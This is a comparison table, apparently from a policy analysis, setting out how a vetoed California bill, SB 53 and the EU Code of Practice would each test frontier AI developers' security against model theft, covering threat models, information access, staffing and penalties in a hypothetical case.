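| Choose the attacker and the test | The bill mentioned advanced persistent threats but required only "reasonable" protection | SB 53 names no attacker, so the developer's own promise is the main test | The Code requires protection against insiders and ten professionals with €1 million; states count if "expected" |
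| Get facts about the developer | Unredacted materials, once a year | Published frameworks, tips and subpoenas; no report of a theft that injures nobody | A report within five days of discovering a theft, Model Reports and formal requests; access to unreleased models is open to dispute |
| Get facts about attackers | Public research and commercial reports | A seat at the state's cybersecurity centre; clearances only with a federal sponsor | ENISA's reports; intelligence only if governments share it |
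| Find people able to assess both | Few firms know both frontier AI and advanced attacks, and the developer would have chosen among them | By November 2025 the office planned to hire an AI expert and investigative technologists | More than 40 safety staff and a 60-member scientific panel, with many other duties |
| Decide and enforce | A signed report; the attorney general could then have sought $50 million for a first violation in the invented case | Must win in court; at most $3 million for three SB 53 violations, with an injunction possible under another law | Can impose a fine of up to $1.8 billion in the invented case, subject to court review; had opened no formal proceedings by 6 December 2026 |
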